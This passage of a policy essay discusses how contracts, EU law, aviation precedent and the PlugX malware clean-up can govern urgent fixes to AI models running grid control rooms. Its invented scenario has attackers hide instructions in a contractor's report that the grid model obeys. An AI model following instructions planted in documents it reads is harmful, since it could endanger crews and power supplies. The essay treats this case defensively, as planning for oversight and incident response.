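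The AI Act comes closer to giving the vendor a right to stop. Under the European Commission's *Article 20*, a provider that has reason to think a high-risk system breaks the Act's rules must "immediately" correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and inform its users. The article doesn't require the operator's consent. An agreement should therefore specify how the vendor will meet this duty in a control room. For example, the vendor could notify the operator, which would then take the model out of service in a safe order.

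The Act also requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the rules, after a "substantial modification". The European Commission's *Article 43* exempts changes to a system that keeps learning if the provider planned and documented them in its first assessment, though this text does not yet include this summer's amendments. For AI in critical infrastructure, the provider does the assessment itself, so the buyer can't treat it as an independent inspection.

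EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the category that includes critical infrastructure and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It also narrowed the term "safety component", which determines whether a grid model is high-risk. The component's intended purpose, as the provider defines it, must be to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A model that only optimises dispatch probably doesn't qualify, but one that advises on re-energising lines near repair crews probably does, unless the vendor describes it as mere assistance. The buyer can avoid a dispute over classification by having the vendor accept the high-risk duties in the contract.

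Another transitional rule could discourage repairs. The duties apply to a system already in service when they begin only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 anyway. A vendor might therefore prefer a shallow filter to a deeper fix that would bring the whole system under the Act. Network operators are still bound by EU cybersecurity and resilience rules and national energy law, according to Bayern Innovativ's *EU Postpones AI Regulations for Critical Infrastructure*.

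### Aircraft directives

Civil aviation has long divided safety decisions between countries. The state of design oversees the company that designed an aircraft, and the state of registry is the country where an airline has registered it. When a danger emerges in service, the state of design often issues an airworthiness directive, a mandatory instruction to inspect, repair or change the aircraft, according to a working paper from ICAO, the UN's aviation agency. The state of registry must then either adopt the directive directly or assess it and take appropriate action, as Sofema Online's *ICAO Annex 8 State Responsibilities Related to Design & Production* explains.

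Information has to flow both ways. According to the working paper, the state of registry must have assured access to the safety information it needs. In return, the state of registry sends the state of design any mandatory instructions of its own, a duty listed in Sofema Online's *Airworthiness Considerations in Conformity with DOC 9760 Requirements*. A grid operator that finds a fault should likewise have to report it, because other countries may be running the same model.

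The state of registry also has the right to ground an aircraft first and to delay its return to service. In March 2019, after two crashes, China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX two days before the United States did. The American regulator cleared the aircraft to fly again in November 2020, but China did not set its own conditions for that until more than a year later.

The comparison with aviation has limits. An airline can ground one type of aircraft and fly others, while a grid has to keep running. Aviation also has an experienced regulator in the country where an aircraft was designed, and other countries can usually trust its directives. No AI vendor's home country has an equivalent regulator for models, so the vendor itself would issue the notice, and the buyer has more reason to check it.

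### The PlugX clean-up

One version of the spying program PlugX spreads through USB drives. In *Unplugging PlugX*, Aime and Meslay (2024), researchers at the French company Sekoia, describe how the company took control, for $7, of an internet address that infected computers still contacted for instructions. Over six months, 2.5 million addresses in more than 170 countries connected to it, with 90,000 to 100,000 on a typical day. Sekoia could have told all of those computers to delete PlugX, but changing strangers' computers without permission is illegal in many countries. The researchers instead proposed "sovereign disinfection", in which each country would decide whether to have PlugX deleted from computers on its own networks.

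Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reports that 34 countries asked for records of their infected networks, 22 expressed interest in remote cleaning, and ten had it done, under the supervision of French prosecutors and police. Sekoia built a website where each country could select the networks to clean. It sent 59,475 cleaning commands to 5,539 addresses. CyberScoop reports that the United States used court warrants to remove PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks.

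The website is worth copying because it let a country approve the cleaning of office computers and leave out a hospital. The consent process worked less well. Fewer than a third of the countries that asked for records completed it, even though the command only removed a spying program. Approving a change to a model in use in a control room is a harder decision. Some of the other 24 countries may have cleaned their networks by other means or lacked a law that allowed remote cleaning. An agreement between a vendor and a buyer can settle the legal authority in advance, which nobody had done for PlugX.

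### One flaw, hour by hour

Suppose that at 2 a.m. on a Tuesday the grid operator's vendor discovers an attack on another customer. The attackers have hidden instructions in a contractor's report, and the model has obeyed them. (The case is invented, but the reporting deadlines are those of the Cyber Resilience Act.)

| Hours after discovery | Who acts | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 0:20 | Vendor | Phones the control room and sends a signed notice with the evidence and the affected versions |
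| 0:30 | Vendor | Stops the grid model from reading outside documents, for up to 72 hours |
| 0:40 | Shift supervisor | Keeps the restriction and has a second engineer check all advice on re-energising lines |
| 3:00 | Operator's security team | Finishes searching last month's reports for similar text and informs the regulator |
| 24:00 | Vendor | Reaches the deadline for its early warning to the authorities |
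| 30:00 | Vendor | Delivers a new filter and system instruction, with examples of attacks that they block |
| 30:15 | Operator | Confirms the files' identity in quarantine and starts the fixed tests |
| 32:15 | Two buyer keyholders | Countersign after the fixed tests and an hour's parallel run |
| 34:15 | Control room | Moves from 10% of recommendations to 100% and lifts the restriction |
| 72:00 | Vendor | Reaches the deadline for its fuller notice |
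| Day 10 | Vendor, operator and regulator | Review the incident |

The supervisor's decision at 0:40 is the difficult one. Contractors' reports show where repair crews are working, so a model that can't read them may give worse advice about re-energising lines. The second engineer's check makes up for that. At 300 such cases a day and two minutes each, it takes about 25 minutes of an engineer's time every hour. If the restriction cuts the risk of a successful attack from 5% a day to 0.5%, the total risk over the 34 hours falls from about 7% to 0.7%.

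The contract should require the vendor to notify the operator directly, so that the operator doesn't have to rely on the official warning. According to a note from the Council of the EU, the response team that receives the warning may delay passing it to other countries' teams because of the nature of the information, because it can't keep the information confidential, or because the reporting platform is compromised or down.

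If the new filter fails its tests, perhaps because it also blocks genuine crew locations, the operator describes the failure without revealing its secret test cases. The restriction still ends after 72 hours unless two keyholders extend it. At the review, the three parties compare the recorded times with the agreed ones and add the attack to the fixed tests. If the vendor later trains new weights to resist such attacks, those weights go through the ten-day routine.

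### The buyer refuses and others suffer

Suppose the operator rejects the fix because it fears the updated model would give worse advice during a cold spell. Attackers then use the unpatched model to send false data to the neighbouring country's grid, and homes there lose power.

The vendor should not be able to force the fix on the operator, because a thief or the vendor's home state could use the same power. But an operator that refuses the fix must, within 24 hours, either impose a restriction that removes most of the danger or refer the decision to its regulator. The regulator can countersign the fix with either of the other keyholders. If both refuse, the regulator needs the legal power to order them to sign or to disconnect the model from outside systems.

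The regulator may side with its own operator, especially if the government distrusts the vendor's home state. The neighbour should therefore have the right to hear about the refusal at once, from the vendor if necessary, so it can cut the data link or check the figures by telephone. A confidentiality clause must not prevent that warning. The two countries could also let a joint body order the fix, which makes sense where their grids are so closely connected that neither can protect itself alone.

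### The vendor objects to a rollback

A vendor may oppose returning to version 7 because attackers are using a flaw in it, and the AI Act could require the vendor to withdraw that version. The vendor should be able to object in writing, name the flaw and recommend restrictions. If the operator restores version 7 anyway, the vendor is no longer liable for damage from the flaw it named.

The vendor must still supply what a safe rollback needs, including the list of known flaws and the settings for version 7. Otherwise, a vendor that objects to a rollback could block it by making the old version unusable. The vendor need not write new fixes for version 7 indefinitely. Thirty days of help would give the operator time to test a corrected version 8, and the vendor could charge a fee for a longer period.

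The vendor of a hosted model might refuse to run an old version on shared servers because doing so endangers other customers. The vendor could instead run version 7 on separate machines at the operator's expense. If the law forbids even that, the operator has to switch to its safe state.

### Disagreement about what counts as a safety update

A vendor that calls a change a safety update can ask for the 24-hour deadline instead of the 60-day one. For example, it might replace the model underneath its product with a newer one and say that the new model resists attacks better, while the operator considers the result a new product.

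The legal categories don't settle this. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) considers a similar swap in a recruitment system and concludes that whether it is a substantial modification depends partly on whether the original assessment anticipated such an update. A provider can therefore influence the answer by describing future changes broadly at the start, so the buyer should read that description before signing the contract. CERRE is a Brussels think tank whose members, including Microsoft and Apple, supported or contributed to the work, though its author takes sole responsibility. The European Commission's *Recital 128* gives a change of operating system as an example of what may make a system legally new, so some routine maintenance could count too.

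CERRE also describes four linked hospital systems. The first estimates the risk of surgery, and an update that follows a plan declared in advance makes it more accurate for elderly patients. But a second system uses the estimates to advise on anaesthetics, and a third uses them to set alarm thresholds. Both may now receive estimates outside the range their makers used to validate them, so an alarm could become less reliable although nobody has changed it. Similarly, a better demand forecast could disrupt a dispatch program that had learned to correct the old forecast's errors.

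The agreement should therefore classify a change by its effects. To use the urgent procedure, the vendor must name the flaw and supply cases that the old version fails and the new one passes. The update must not change advice unrelated to the flaw by more than the old version's answers already vary by chance. A change to 1% of recommendations would appear only about four times in the roughly 417 produced by an hour's parallel run, so the operator should also replay stored cases. If the update fails this test, it follows the procedure for new weights while a restriction contains the flaw.

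When the operator reports a danger and the vendor replies that the model is working as designed, the vendor should have to explain its answer in writing. The operator can restrict the function in the meantime.

### Silence after a deadline

If the operator hasn't answered within 24 hours, the decision on an urgent fix passes to the regulator, as it does after a refusal. Silence should never count as approval of new weights, because an intruder or a hostile government could send them just before a holiday, when no one may be there to review them. If the operator hasn't answered a request to install new weights after 60 days, the old version stays in use, the regulator receives a notice, and the operator must explain the delay in writing.

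Deadlines must bind the vendor too. If it doesn't respond within 24 hours to a report of dangerous advice, the operator should be free to show the evidence to outside specialists, even if the contract otherwise keeps the evidence confidential.

### Who pays

An operator should owe nothing for waiting within the agreed period. If it waits longer without the regulator's approval, it should pay for the losses the fix would have prevented, including its neighbours' losses. This would give it a reason to consider harm to others when deciding how long to wait.

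Countersigning an update shouldn't make the operator responsible for everything in it. The vendor knows how it made the update, while the operator has seen only a sample of its behaviour. If signing made the operator liable for every fault, the vendor would have less reason to test and the operator would have good reason never to sign. The vendor should be liable for faults that the agreed tests couldn't reveal, and the two could share the loss if the operator skipped a test that would have caught the fault.

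Liability caps matter as much as these rules. Software contracts often limit the vendor's liability to about a year's fees. Suppose those fees are 2 million, a bad update does 100 million of damage, and each update has a 2% chance of being bad. Removing that risk would save the country an average of 2 million per update, but the vendor only 40,000. A higher cap backed by insurance would narrow the gap, although the vendor would probably raise its price to cover the insurance.

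Injured people may have claims that the contract can't remove. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, due to apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. A manufacturer can be liable for a defect that its update introduced, or for failing to supply an update needed for safety. The directive protects individuals, so the grid company still needs its contract to recover its own losses.

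### Disputes and drills

Because arbitration can take months and an attack may leave only hours to respond, the agreement could name an on-call engineer from a third country, acceptable to both sides. The engineer would have four hours to decide which approved version should run, and with what restrictions, until the parties settle the rest. If the engineer doesn't decide in time, the operator's choice stands unless it endangers people outside its network, in which case the regulator decides. An arbitrator can work out later who should pay. The engineer would hold no key, so neither government could use the role to install anything.

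ICAO's *Airworthiness Manual* stresses that agreements between authorities must clearly define what each one does, so that together they meet all their obligations. A drill is the best way to find the gaps. Sekoia needed a week to build its PlugX website, but the restriction in the grid case lasts only 72 hours, so the contacts, forms and secure connections need to exist beforehand.

The parties might hold two drills a year, one of them at night and without warning. One drill could have the vendor send a validly signed but deliberately faulty update to the quarantine machines, to see whether the operator rejects it. In another, a keyholder could be unreachable while the control room refuses a fix, so that the regulator has to use its powers. Somebody should record how long each step takes. If getting two signatures takes 30 hours, the operator needs more people authorised to sign before it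 asks for a longer deadline.
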